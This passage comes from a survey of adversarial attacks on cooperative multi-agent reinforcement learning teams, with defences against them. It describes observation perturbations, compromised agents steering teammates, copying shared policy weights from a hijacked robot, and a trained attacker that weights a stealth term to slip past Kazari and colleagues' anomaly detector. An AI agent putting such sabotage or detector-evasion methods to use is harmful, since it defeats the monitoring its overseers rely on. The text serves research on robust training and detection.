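Multiplying the first two rows entry by entry, for example, gives +1, −1, +1 and −1, which add up to 0. The construction that Andam and colleagues use works only for sizes that are powers of two, so the attack leaves any remaining inputs unchanged. On an SMAC map where each agent has 105 inputs, it alters 64.

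The box-pushing team also shows how not knowing the policy limits the attacker. Suppose all three agents share agent 3's weights and receive the observation used above. The three rows then raise the lead of "forward" by ε, 4ε and ε, which makes all three agents more certain of the correct action. Reversing every sign keeps the rows just as perpendicular but lowers the leads by the same amounts. With ε = 0.16, this changes only one agent's action. Without knowing the policy, the attacker cannot tell which version is harmful.

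Random signs have the same weakness, and two random sign patterns are nearly perpendicular when there are many inputs. The cosine of the angle between them (0 means perpendicular) is typically about 0.1 in magnitude with 105 inputs and about 0.26 with 15. Hadamard's advantage over random signs should therefore shrink as observations get longer, at least if it works because of perpendicularity.

### Results on 22 tasks

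Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten Level-Based Foraging tasks with three or four agents, six warehouse tasks with four robots, and six combat scenarios from SMAC and its successor SMACv2 with 5 to 27 units. Most of the teams had trained with MAPPO. Each result is the average of the middle half of the returns from 50 episodes.

Misalign was compared with three kinds of baseline. A white-box attack used the policies' parameters to lower the probability of each agent's best action. An imitation attack used a surrogate for the same purpose, trained on 5,000 recorded environment steps, the amount of data Misalign normally used. The third kind was random noise, which required no knowledge of the policies. Of the several types tested, one randomly added either +ε or −ε to every input.

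Misalign matched or beat the imitation attack in several tasks without using any data on actions. Both attacks had the same amount of data, which may favour Misalign because an imitation attack might keep improving with more. The damage Misalign caused hardly changed when Andam and colleagues varied the recordings from 1,000 steps to 100,000, so 1,000 steps were enough, or 4,000 individual observations in a warehouse with four robots. Inkawhich and colleagues, whose imitators rivalled surrogates trained in the environment, repeatedly filled a store of 100,000 examples to train them.

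The attack also takes little compute. A single gradient step often did nearly as well as ten, and small recurrent networks generally predicted better than larger, more complex ones.

How Misalign and Hadamard compared depended on the task:

- **Foraging.** Both attacks were effective, and much more so in the variants where agents can collect food only if all of them act on it together. When agents saw only their surroundings, Hadamard usually did at least as much damage as Misalign.
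- **Warehouse.** With the narrowest view, a 3 × 3 square around each robot, Hadamard did more damage than Misalign. The gap narrowed as the view widened. Robots that see little have less in common, which makes it harder for the alignment network to learn anything useful.
- **Combat.** Misalign was effective in every scenario. In several of them, Hadamard did barely better than random noise.

The last result is expected, because long random patterns are nearly perpendicular and agents in these scenarios have 82 to 285 inputs, while the foragers have only 15 to 18. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that the number of inputs is the cause.

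Lost reward can also understate the harm, because a team that eventually collects all the food may have taken far longer than usual. In a foraging task with three agents that could see the whole 8 × 8 grid, Misalign lengthened episodes by 6% at ε = 0.1, 52% at ε = 0.2 and 193% at ε = 0.5. On a 10 × 10 grid where agents saw only one square in each direction, the smallest perturbations shortened episodes by up to 10%.

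The abstract says Hadamard's attacker has "no access whatsoever". That is true of its knowledge, but by default it alters more than half of every agent's inputs at every step. Andam and colleagues compare it to someone who spoofs GPS or lidar signals without seeing the original measurements, but such a spoofer would normally reach a few sensor readings, not most of a whole team's inputs.

### One agent out of three

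Much of the reasoning behind both attacks no longer applies when the attacker can alter only one agent. Perpendicularity requires at least two perturbations, so with one compromised agent, Hadamard only adds a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. That pattern is no different from one the attacker could have drawn at random.

Misalign can still increase the prediction error, but by less. If the attacker can alter only agent 3's distance reading, its best option is to move that reading by ε. The prediction is then off by ε for agent 3 and by ε/2 for each of the others, because agent 3's false reading enters their predictions. The average squared error is 0.5ε², a quarter of the 2ε² possible when the attacker alters all three readings. Altering two readings achieves 1.5ε², or three quarters.

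In the experiments, Misalign remained strong when the attacker altered at least half of the agents, and it performed better than Hadamard when the attacker altered fewer. One agent out of three is below that threshold.

Andam and colleagues plot the total damage from attacking one agent as curves, and their tables show how much more damage the attacker does by choosing the right agent. The attacker uses the alignment network to find the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', assuming that these carry the most widely shared information. It then adds Hadamard perturbations to those agents. The table gives the extra loss compared with picking agents at random, in percentage points of the team's normal return, for two foraging tasks with three agents.

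| Task | Agents altered | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of one square, ordinary food | 1 of 3 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| View of one square, ordinary food | 2 of 3 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 19.3 |
| View of two squares, all must cooperate | 1 of 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| View of two squares, all must cooperate | 2 of 3 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 |

These figures measure the loss beyond what attacking a randomly chosen agent causes, not the total damage from attacking one agent. They also vary too much to support a firm rule. In the first task, choosing one agent well adds 19 points at the largest budget but only one point at the next largest. In the second, choosing well makes little difference when one agent is attacked but a great deal when two are. For one warehouse robot out of four, the extra loss ranged from 9.8 points to slightly below zero, so in one case a random choice caused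 slightly more damage.

To choose an agent this way, the attacker must read every agent's observation to compute the prediction errors, and must be able to alter any agent the network might select, even though it alters only one. Misalign needs every agent's observation even when the target is fixed in advance, because it predicts each observation from all the others. A white-box attack on a fixed agent needs that agent's parameters but reads only that agent's observations. An attacker who has broken into a single robot may well be able to copy its network but cannot see what its teammates observe, so the white-box attack is more realistic in that case.

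## What can an attacker do with access only to its own agent?

An attacker with own-agent access can only see what one team member observes and act through that member. If it controls agent 3 of the box-pushing team, it receives the observation o₃, remembers the history h₃ and picks the action a₃. It cannot read or alter what agents 1 and 2 observe.

An attacker that controls only agent 3 can still obstruct the team by pushing backward. It can also affect its teammates' decisions without tampering with their inputs, because agent 3's position and actions change what they observe. Research on this kind of influence began with games between opponents.

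### Adversarial policies in two-player games

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, asked whether an attacker can fool a trained policy just by behaving strangely in front of it. A pedestrian, for example, can change a self-driving car's camera images only by moving, not by adding noise to the pixels. They started with simulated robots that had learned by playing against each other for at least 680 million steps, froze one player's policy, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The new opponent could play unlimited games and was rewarded only for winning.

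In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86%, even though it never stood up and instead lay on the ground in contorted positions. Gleave and colleagues then effectively blinded the runner to the blocker by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but did worse than before against the ordinary one. The adversarial blocker must therefore have won by influencing what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

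The method worked less well when the attacker's agent had less freedom. In sumo, a fighter that falls over loses, so the attacker's fighter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the kneeling fighter did worse than ordinary opponents. The method was even less effective when the fighters were four-legged "ants", whose joint positions take up 15 numbers in the other side's observation instead of 24. An agent that supplies only one or two of its teammates' inputs may therefore have little ability to disrupt them this way.

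Gleave and colleagues deliberately left out cooperative games. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so a policy that does worse has a flaw. They note that in a cooperative task such as driving, even the best policy may be exploitable. In the box-pushing task, the team earns 0 if agent 3 pushes backward, however well agents 1 and 2 have learned to push. A fall in a team's reward therefore doesn't prove that the attacker has fooled its teammates.

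### How Adversarial Minority Influence steers teammates

Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), which Li and colleagues first posted in 2023, applies adversarial policies to cooperative teams. The teammates' policies are frozen, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem and could train only on a reward for harming the team. AMI adds a bonus for steering the teammates.

To compute the bonus, the attacker needs a measure of its influence. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let a be the compromised agent's action now and b a teammate's action at the next step. Given the current state and the teammates' current actions, their mutual information is

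I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a),

where H(b) is the uncertainty about b, and H(b | a) is the uncertainty that remains once a is known.

Li and colleagues use a small example to show why mutual information is a poor reward for an attacker. A teammate goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, whatever the attacker does, so the entropy of its action, H(b), is always about 0.72 bits. If the attacker acts independently, the entropy of the teammate's action given the attacker's, H(b | a), is also 0.72, and the mutual information is 0. If the attacker always goes the same way as its teammate, H(b | a) falls to 0 and the mutual information rises to 0.72, so the attacker gets the highest possible bonus by conforming, without influencing its teammate.

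In the example, the attacker responds to its teammate's action, whereas in the real attack the attacker acts one step earlier. But it can still lower H(b | a) by choosing actions that make its teammates easier to predict. That may well mean behaving normally, because trained agents tend to be most predictable in familiar situations.

AMI therefore drops H(b | a) and keeps H(b). In the example, H(b) is always 0.72, so the attacker gains nothing by copying. AMI estimates H(b) by using a neural network to predict the teammate's next action for each action the attacker might take, then averaging these predictions over the attacker's policy. H(b) is highest when the average gives each of the teammate's actions the same probability.

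The remaining term, H(b), doesn't measure only influence either. It is also high in situations where a teammate is undecided for reasons unrelated to the attacker, so an attacker rewarded for H(b) alone could collect the bonus by seeking out those situations.

Unpredictable teammates can still succeed, so AMI replaces the uniform distribution with a target action for each teammate. A second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", chooses these targets. It receives the true state and is trained on the attacker's reward, but its choices are used only to compute the attacker's bonus and are never executed in the environment.

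Suppose the oracle's target for agent 1 is "idle". After agent 3 pushes forward, agent 1 pushes forward with probability 0.9 and idles with probability 0.1. After agent 3 idles, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. For discrete actions, the bonus is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the average prediction and the target:

- If agent 3's policy is always to push forward, the bonus is −(0.9 + 0.9) = −1.8.
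- If its policy is always to idle, the bonus is −(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.6.

AMI adds up the bonuses for all teammates, multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds the result to the attacker's reward. With λ = 0.1, agent 3 receives 0.12 more per step for idling, on top of its reward for the direct harm to the team.

The oracle has to learn which targets the attacker can influence a teammate to adopt, because other targets don't help the attacker. On the SMAC map where ten marines face eleven, it gave clear targets to two marines that were easy to influence and targets closer to random to one that was hard to influence.

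Training repeats four steps:

1. The compromised agent plays with the frozen teammates in a simulator.
2. The prediction network learns from the teammates' recorded actions.
3. The oracle adjusts its targets to increase the attacker's reward.
4. The compromised agent adjusts its policy to increase that reward plus the weighted bonus.

At deployment, the attacker needs only the compromised agent's policy. Fang and colleagues later used a similar one-way influence to train the backdoored agent in BLAST.

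### Results in simulation and on real robots

Li and colleagues tested AMI on six SMAC maps and six multi-agent MuJoCo tasks, in which agents control different joints of one simulated robot. All teams had trained with MAPPO, and the attacker always controlled the first agent. They compared AMI with Gleave and colleagues' method, two later refinements of that method, and an observation attack adapted to choose the agent's actions directly. Over five runs per task, AMI did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tasks.

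On HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints and one agent per joint, the reward for forward speed fell 97%, from about 2,310 to 73. As with the ant, one badly moving joint could account for much of this loss. The comparison with the baselines is better evidence of the effect of AMI's bonus, because the baselines control the same joint.

On SMAC, Li and colleagues gave each team an extra unit, trained the enlarged team together and then took over that unit. The extra unit keeps the battle fair, although its teammates may have learned to rely on it. They report the attacker's reward, which counts losses on both sides, because several attacks might reduce the win rate to zero but differ in how many enemies survive. However, this makes AMI hard to compare with attacks measured by win rate. On a map with three Stalkers and six Zealots on each side, AMI beat the baselines from eight of the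 nine positions the attacker could occupy.

Further tests on that map and on HalfCheetah support the argument against mutual information. Removing either the filter or the targets weakened the attack. On HalfCheetah, AMI without the filter did worse than Gleave and colleagues' method, which has no bonus. Rewarding plain mutual information also often did worse than using no bonus, and the gap grew as its weight increased. The best λ was 0.1 on the SMAC map and 1 on HalfCheetah, so an attacker has to tune it for each task.

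In the battle of ten marines against eleven, the attacker split its teammates into two groups. The first group reached the enemy before the second, and the teammates scattered their fire over different targets. The enemy killed the first group, then concentrated its fire on the rest.

Li and colleagues also tried AMI on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had to gather at one spot in an arena two metres square. They trained the attack in simulation, froze it and ran each method ten times on the real robots, from matched starting positions. On a score based on the distances between robots, AMI beat the best baseline by 5.43 on average, a statistically significant difference.

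Photographs of the final positions show that under the baselines, the compromised robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine joined the compromised robot instead. If one robot stands at distance d from the group, nine pairs of robots are d apart. If two robots stand there together, 16 pairs are. Luring away one teammate therefore raises the total distance between robots by 78%, even though eight of the nine uncompromised robots still met.

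### What AMI's attacker has, and when

| | Preparation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The true state, every agent's actions, its own agent's history | Its own agent's history |
| Controls | One agent's actions | The same agent's actions |
| Reward | One that measures harm to the team | None needed |
| Teammates | Frozen policies in a simulator, for as many episodes as it likes | The same frozen policies |
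| Model of the teammates | A network that predicts their actions | None |
| Teammates' parameters | None | None |
| Choice of agent | None | None, and it cannot switch |

Li and colleagues state that the attacker can't obtain the team's reward. But in the MuJoCo tasks, it trains on the negative of the team's reward for speed, which is the team's whole reward except for a small penalty for large movements. On SMAC, its reward includes damage to the enemy, which is also part of the team's reward. The attacker therefore has most of the information it is assumed to lack.

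Even at deployment, an attacker can learn a lot from one agent's history. In the e-puck2 experiment, a central motion-capture system gave each robot its distance and relative angles to every other robot, so the attacker could work out the whole team's positions. The experiment shows that the attack can work on real robots as well as in simulation, but not that it works when the compromised agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

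### Without a simulator containing the teammates

An attacker without a simulator could try to learn while the real team is working, but this would be slow. Training one of Gleave and colleagues' opponents for 20 million steps took about eight hours on four processor cores. A physical robot that acts ten times per second would need 23 days of continuous operation to take that many steps, and its early attempts might reveal the attack.

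The attacker would also have trouble telling whether its attempts were working. In a competitive game, a player knows when it has won, but a deployed team usually receives no reward. Agent 3 can perhaps see whether the box is moving, but a marine that has left the battle can't see how the others are doing.

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) studies attackers with a limited view, though they are outside the team they attack. The attacker controls a whole team of prey and trains it against a frozen team of predators. The attacker learns a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey might see at once. Because some of these numbers rarely occur, the policies share recorded steps, mostly with those for similar numbers.

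In one test, two prey faced three predators, and each predator was hidden from the prey with probability 0.25. The predators caught prey in 90% of episodes when the prey followed a simple fixed rule, and in 92% when the prey had trained against predators of their own. The catch rate fell to 78% when the prey trained against the frozen predators without SUB-PLAY's separate policies, and to 58% with SUB-PLAY.

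Seeing the predators made little difference to the catch rate, which was 63% when the prey could see all of them and 64% when they could see none. The prey mostly fled to the edges of the map at top speed, which requires little information about the predators. An attacker may therefore need much less information to carry out an attack than to learn it.

The attacker still had to train over many games against the predators it would later face. Ma and colleagues hope eventually to train on recorded data instead. The attacker also could not rely on practice against just any predators. Against predators that followed a simple hand-written rule, the SUB-PLAY prey were caught slightly more often than prey that followed a fixed rule. An attacker who trains with a stand-in for the real team may have the same problem.

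An attacker may find it more practical to buy the team. Ma and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might sell the same policies to many customers and leave them unchanged for months or years. An attacker could practise on its own copy and then use the attack against other customers' teams. But this gives the attacker a whole team to experiment with, which is far more than access to only its own agent.

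An attacker that can't practice in a simulator is limited to crude sabotage, such as pushing backward or acting randomly, which takes no training. This may be enough, since random actions by one agent ruined the performance of the team that Lin and colleagues attacked. Without a simulator, the attacker mainly loses the ability to steer its teammates.

### Holding a place in the team or holding the machine

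Li and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can obtain an agent. The attacker can join a system legitimately, as a car on a shared road or a worker in a computing cluster, or hijack an existing member, such as one drone in a swarm. AMI works the same way in both cases, but what the attacker can know differs. A hijacked drone may have the team's policy stored on it, whereas someone who joins with their own car may never see the software in the others.

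If the team uses parameter sharing, the compromised agent carries the same weights as its teammates, so an attacker who reads its memory gains white-box knowledge of every policy in the team. Shared networks often take the agent's number as an extra input so that agents can behave differently, but the attacker can enter a teammate's number to get that teammate's policy. This follows from the definition of parameter sharing, but experiments are needed to measure how much damage it adds.

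Suppose all three box-pushing agents share the linear policy from the earlier example, and agent 1 receives the same observation as before, so "forward" scores 0.6 higher than "backward". The first number in the observation, 0.5, measures how close agent 3 is, and its weights for the two actions differ by 2. The attacker, which controls agent 3, can calculate from its own copy of the weights that "backward" will score higher once this number falls below 0.2. It then moves agent 3 away until agent 1 prefers to push backward. No perturbation budget limits the change, because agent 1's reading is accurate.

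An attacker with white-box knowledge can change its teammates' inputs only by acting in the environment, and it has to estimate what each teammate currently observes. If the policies have memory, it must estimate their histories as well. But it can run copies of the shared network in its own simulator as the frozen teammates that AMI needs for training, so all it lacks is a good enough model of the environment.

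The argument fails if every agent has a separate network, because the captured weights then describe only the captured agent. The attacker could still use them as a surrogate for the other agents, but the attack might not transfer. Many mixed teams share a network among some agents but not all. If all drones share one network and all ground robots share another, capturing a drone exposes only the drones' network.

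Encrypting the weights protects them while the machine is switched off. But the machine normally has to decrypt them to choose an action, and an attacker who controls the running system may be able to copy them from memory. Special hardware can prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights where other software can't read them. Even then, an attacker who can send observations to the hardware and see its outputs can query the shared policy.

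With remote inference, the machine stores no policy. It sends its observations to a server and receives actions. An attacker who hijacks the machine can submit false observations and record the resulting actions, but the server can log these queries, limit them to one per step or disconnect the agent. At one query per step, the attacker would need 192 steps to estimate one gradient for a policy like the Stalker's, but Li and colleagues' SMAC battles last at most 150 steps.

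## How does the damage change if the teammates expect an attacker?

In most attack experiments, the teammates trained only with loyal partners, and their policies are frozen, so they can't learn from the attack. This assumption about the defenders affects the damage, just as the attacker's access does.

In the example where two robots must choose the same door, a robot that always went left earned the team 0 against an attacker, and one that tossed a coin earned it 0.5 on average. A robot that learned with a loyal partner has no reason to toss a coin, but one that expects an attacker does. If it can also wait until its partner has chosen, it picks the same door and the team earns 1. The attacker controls the same robot in each case, so the differences come from what the other robot expects and who moves first.

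In a standard test, developers fix the team's policies, and the attacker then trains against them with no limit on training time. A fixed policy can still respond to an attack within an episode, because the agent's history includes its partners' earlier behavior. But the response is unlikely to be useful unless the team trained with misbehaving partners.

### Do attacks on unprepared teams exaggerate the damage?

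Wu, Wang and colleagues argued in *Model and Method* (2022) that studying attacks at deployment may exaggerate the damage because the team never anticipated an attacker. They instead studied attacks during training, when the agents experience the effects and can adapt.

Agents in training sometimes explore, meaning they try random actions to discover better ones. The attacker in *Model and Method* interferes with how actions are sampled, but so little that the other agents can't tell the attack from exploration. For example, if agent 3 of the box-pushing team normally tries a random action on one step in ten, the attacker could choose some of those actions. Wu, Wang and colleagues derived two attacks by modelling how the sampled actions change the stored experience the team learns from, and how that experience changes the team's performance. In their experiments, both attacks significantly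 undermined the learning algorithms by upsetting the balance between exploring and using what the team had already learned.

Being able to adapt therefore did not protect these teams. But the attacker also needed access to training, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is not always feasible. Studies of robust training test the exaggeration claim more directly by running the same attack at deployment against two teams, only one of which trained with attackers.

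### Beliefs about who is loyal

In their Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues trained agents to estimate during an episode which partner, if any, an attacker controls. Each agent has a hidden type, loyal or controlled, that stays fixed for the episode, and at most one agent is controlled. At every step, each loyal agent updates its belief p(θ | hᵢ), the probability of each combination of types θ given its history hᵢ.

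Suppose agents 1 and 2 can disconnect agent 3 from the box and push alone, which earns 5 per step. A loyal agent 3 pushes backward by mistake on 10% of steps, a controlled one pushes backward on 90%, and either pushes forward on the rest. Keeping agent 3 connected earns an average of 9 per step if it is loyal and 1 if it is controlled. If p is the probability that it is controlled, keeping it connected earns an average of 9 − 8p, so its teammates should disconnect it once p exceeds 0.5.

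If p starts at 0.1, one backward push raises it to

0.1(0.9) / [0.1(0.9) + 0.9(0.1)] = 0.5,

and a second raises it to 0.9. Agents 1 and 2 then disconnect agent 3. A team that decides once, using only the starting value of 0.1, keeps agent 3 connected because 8.2 is more than 5. It then earns 1 per step whenever agent 3 is controlled.

Li and colleagues call these two approaches *ex interim* and *ex ante*. Let π be the team's policy, π̂ the attacker's, and V_θ the team's expected return when the types are θ. The approaches differ only in the probabilities that the team uses:

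- *Ex ante*: maximise over π the average of min over π̂ of V_θ, using the starting probabilities p(θ).
- *Ex interim*: maximise the same quantity, using the current belief p(θ | h).

The solution is an equilibrium of a Bayesian game, in which players don't know one another's types. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, although the agents may have to randomise. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst attacker, because the agents' beliefs converge to the true types. This guarantee doesn't cover a short battle, and an attacker who acts loyally until a decisive moment gives little warning.

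An agent can't compute the belief with Bayes' rule at deployment because it doesn't know the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the belief from the agent's history, using the true types as labels. Half of the training episodes had no attacker. In the rest, the attacker controlled one randomly chosen agent. The attacker learned faster than the team, so its attacks were always close to the worst possible for the team's current policy.

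To test the team, the researchers froze it, including its belief network, and trained a new attacker to control each agent in turn. The team earned close to the highest reward achievable under attack in a simple matrix game, a foraging task and the SMAC battle of four marines against three. It did about as well as a team that knew each agent's true type. In the earlier example from this battle, the marines that wrongly fell back when a compromised teammate advanced had also trained with attackers, but *ex ante*, without beliefs.

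When nobody attacked, the belief-based team did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. This is partly because Li and colleagues saved a more robust version only if it had not lost reward without an attack. The method also requires training an attacker and a belief network.

The training covered only attackers that control actions, but Li and colleagues also tested random actions, false observations and attackers trained against a different algorithm. Averaged over all the attacks, the team's reward was about 6% higher than the baselines' in the matrix game and the foraging task, and 25% higher on SMAC. The team also resisted false observations, because these affect the teammates only through the misled agent's actions. But RMAAC, a method that trains against false observations, failed against hostile actions.

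### Training against varied attackers

A team that trains against one attacker may learn to handle only that attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains teams against a changing population of attackers. Its method, ROMANCE, keeps an archive of attackers, selects the more damaging ones, and trains them further with a bonus for behaving differently from one another. It adds the resulting attackers to the archive if they differ enough from those already in it. The team and the attackers take turns learning.

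Each attacker chooses when to intervene and which agent to override, then forces the action that the agent's own network scores lowest. It could force between four and eight actions per game, depending on the SMAC map.

Yuan and colleagues tested QMIX teams on six maps against ROMANCE attackers from separate training runs. The table gives average win rates across the maps. RARL is an older method that trains against a single learned attacker.

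| Training | No attack | Random attack | Unseen ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| RARL | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

The same kind of attack lowered the win rate of the unprepared teams by 63 percentage points and that of the ROMANCE teams by 13. For this attack, testing only unprepared teams would greatly overstate the damage to a prepared one. ROMANCE also did little harm when nobody attacked. It lowered the win rate by about four points on the map with eight marines but raised it by five on 2s3z, while RARL lowered the average by eight points.

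The teams also behaved differently. In one game, an attack drew a Marauder unit away from the group. The unprepared team kept fighting without it and suffered heavy losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for it to return.

The protection weakened when the attacker forced more actions than the team had trained against. On 2s3z, a team trained with ROMANCE against eight forced actions won 82% of games with eight forced actions, 67% with ten and 42% with fourteen. The unprepared team won 27%, 12% and 3%, respectively.

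Unlike the attackers in Li and colleagues' tests, these attackers did not train against the finished team. An attacker that did might do more damage, just as Xue and colleagues' retrained attacker got past a message filter that had stopped the original one. The results also don't show how a ROMANCE team performs when an attacker controls one agent for the whole game.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

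Teammates can learn to limit the damage from an attack on one agent by helping it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that exploits this:

1. A neural network predicts how the battle will develop, and the attacker uses the prediction to choose a moment when the attack should most reduce the team's estimated value.
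2. The attacker overrides a randomly chosen agent for one step.
3. It calculates how much a learning update based on the resulting loss would change each other agent's action scores. The agents with the largest changes are the ones it expects to respond.
4. It overrides those agents for the next three steps.

The attacker needs the team's value function and control over several agents, so it is much stronger than one with a single compromised agent. Lee and colleagues also used the attack to train a defence, WALL. They compared it with other methods on the same six maps, again with attackers from separate training runs:

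| Training | No attack | Random attack | ROMANCE attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Training against ROMANCE's varied attackers, which all override one agent at a time, helped less against Wolfpack than training with random attacks did. On the map with eight marines, the ROMANCE team won 28.6% of games under Wolfpack. WALL had the best average results against every attack, including the two it had not trained against, with no loss of performance when there was no attack.

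Training against a stronger attacker did not always make the team more robust. With eight marines, WALL worked best when Wolfpack targeted three helpers, while targeting four made learning worse. Choosing the most damaging agent as the first target, instead of a random one, also produced less robust teams, probably because the attacks were less varied.

The two tables should not be combined, because unprepared teams won 69.6% of games against ROMANCE attackers in Lee and colleagues' tests but only 32% in Yuan and colleagues' tests, although both used QMIX on the same maps.

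*ROMANCE* and *WALL* both train against forced actions. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer training method and compares it with both. The comparison also includes QMIX teams trained against false observations, some computed with FGSM and others chosen by a learned attacker.

### Detecting a compromised agent

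Teammates can also watch for suspicious behavior. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gave each agent a network that predicts every other agent's next action from its own observations. These networks learn after the team's policies are frozen. Agent i then scores agent j's recent behavior as

cᵢⱼ = average of log[p(aⱼ) / max p(a)],

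where p(aⱼ) is the predicted probability of the action that agent j took, and max p(a) is the probability of the most likely action. If the score falls below a threshold, agent i treats agent j as compromised. Dividing by the highest probability avoids penalising an agent in situations where its behavior is hard to predict.

Suppose agent 1 predicts that agent 3 will push forward with probability 0.9 and backward with probability 0.1. A forward push scores 0 and a backward push about −2.2. A loyal agent 3 averages −0.22, and one that always pushes backward averages −2.2. An attacker that wants to keep its average above a detection threshold of −0.5 can push backward on at most 23% of steps. The team then earns about 7.7 per step, down from 9 with a loyal agent 3. An attacker that doesn't care about detection can reduce the reward to 0.

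An attacker who must stay undetected can never do more damage than one who doesn't have to, because the second attacker can use every strategy available to the first. The size of the difference depends on whether behavior that looks normal can harm the team.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector against direct control of one agent's actions and against Lin and colleagues' observation attack. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector rates an attacked episode as more suspicious than a normal one. On two SMAC maps, AUC was at least 0.999 for both attacks. In a foraging task, it was 0.979 for direct control and 0.873 for the observation attack. On the SMAC map MMM, where games can last 150 steps, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average to detect an attack, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began partway through the game, the detector needed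 about 20 steps or fewer.

They then trained an attacker that knows the detector's predictions and thresholds. Its reward is

−R + Σ λᵢzᵢ,

where R is the team's reward, zᵢ is how normal its latest action looks to agent i, and λᵢ is the weight on avoiding detection by that agent. Larger weights made the attack harder to detect but less harmful in the SMAC tasks and in a predator-prey game.

The foraging task was the exception. There, an attacker that tried to avoid detection did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, yet the team detected it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may overlap too little for them to predict one another's actions, or that the task may require such precise coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

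Detection limits the damage only if the team responds. Suppose agent 3 pushes backward for five steps before its teammates detect it and force it to idle. Over a 20-step episode, they earn a total reward of 15 × 6 = 90, compared with 0 if they never detect it and 120 if it idles from the start. A false alarm lowers their reward by 4 per step, because they lose a loyal agent's help. Kazari and colleagues propose removing the compromised agent or adjusting the others' policies, but their experiments measure detection, not how much reward the team recovers.

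*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extended the method to continuous actions, such as motor commands. Each agent predicts the others' actions as a bell-shaped distribution and scores how far the actual action falls from its centre. If the predictions are accurate, the score for an action with d components averages −d/2 in every situation. The detector adds up deviations from this average in both directions, so it can also flag an agent whose actions are suspiciously close to the prediction. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 for the most harmful attacks in all four test tasks.

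A detector can also be given information it would not have in practice. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tests detectors on teams of traffic signals, of which 10%, 20% or 30% are compromised. The attacks include signals stuck in one phase and signals that report inverted queue lengths. In the controlled experiments, the detector is given the true share of compromised signals and flags that share of the team, starting with the most suspicious. This tests how well it ranks the signals, but a real operator would also have to decide how many to flag.

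### Learning during an attack without finding the attacker

Sun and Wang drop the assumption that the team stops learning once deployed. Their algorithm keeps improving the team's plan during an attack without identifying the compromised agents. It is designed to reduce "security regret", the gap between the highest worst-case return any policy could achieve and the worst-case return of the policy in use.

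Suppose the best policy guarantees a return of 5. The current policy earns 4 against the actual attacker but would earn only 1 against the worst one. The current policy's security regret is 5 − 1 = 4. Of this, 5 − 4 = 1 is the shortfall against the actual attacker, and the other 4 − 1 = 3 is damage that the attacker could have done but didn't.

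## How does reported damage depend on the assumptions of the test?

When two papers report different damage, they usually also differ in the team, task and attacker, so their figures can't show which difference mattered. Tests of several attacks on the same team are more useful.

In an early test of this kind, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked QMIX and MAPPO teams on two SMAC maps, 2s3z and 11m, which has eleven marines on each side. They used the traitor and the flipped rewards described earlier, as well as FGSM with ε = 0.05 to make each agent's best action look worse. The table gives the share of games won, with the average team reward (at most 20) in brackets.

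| Map and algorithm | No attack | Observations altered | One agent's actions controlled | Rewards flipped in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 97% (19.7) | 9% (11.9) | 0% (10.1) | 0% (5.3) |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% (20.0) | 66% (17.9) | 0% (11.6) | 0% (0.0) |
| 11m, QMIX | 100% (20.0) | 0% (9.8) | 6% (9.9) | 0% (0.0) |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100% (20.0) | 31% (14.6) | 0% (10.5) | 0% (5.9) |

Which attack does more damage depends on the training algorithm. On 11m, altered observations did slightly more damage than the traitor did to the QMIX team, but much less to the MAPPO team. Guo and colleagues suggest that the central network used in training causes this difference, because the agents' own networks have the same structure under both algorithms.

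The table compares whole threat models, because its columns also differ in how many agents are attacked and what the attacker needs, not only in where the attack occurs. The traitor is one agent, whereas the observation attack targets every agent, according to Chen and colleagues, who later used it as a baseline. FGSM needs the policies' parameters, the traitor has to train against the frozen team, and the reward attack needs access to training.

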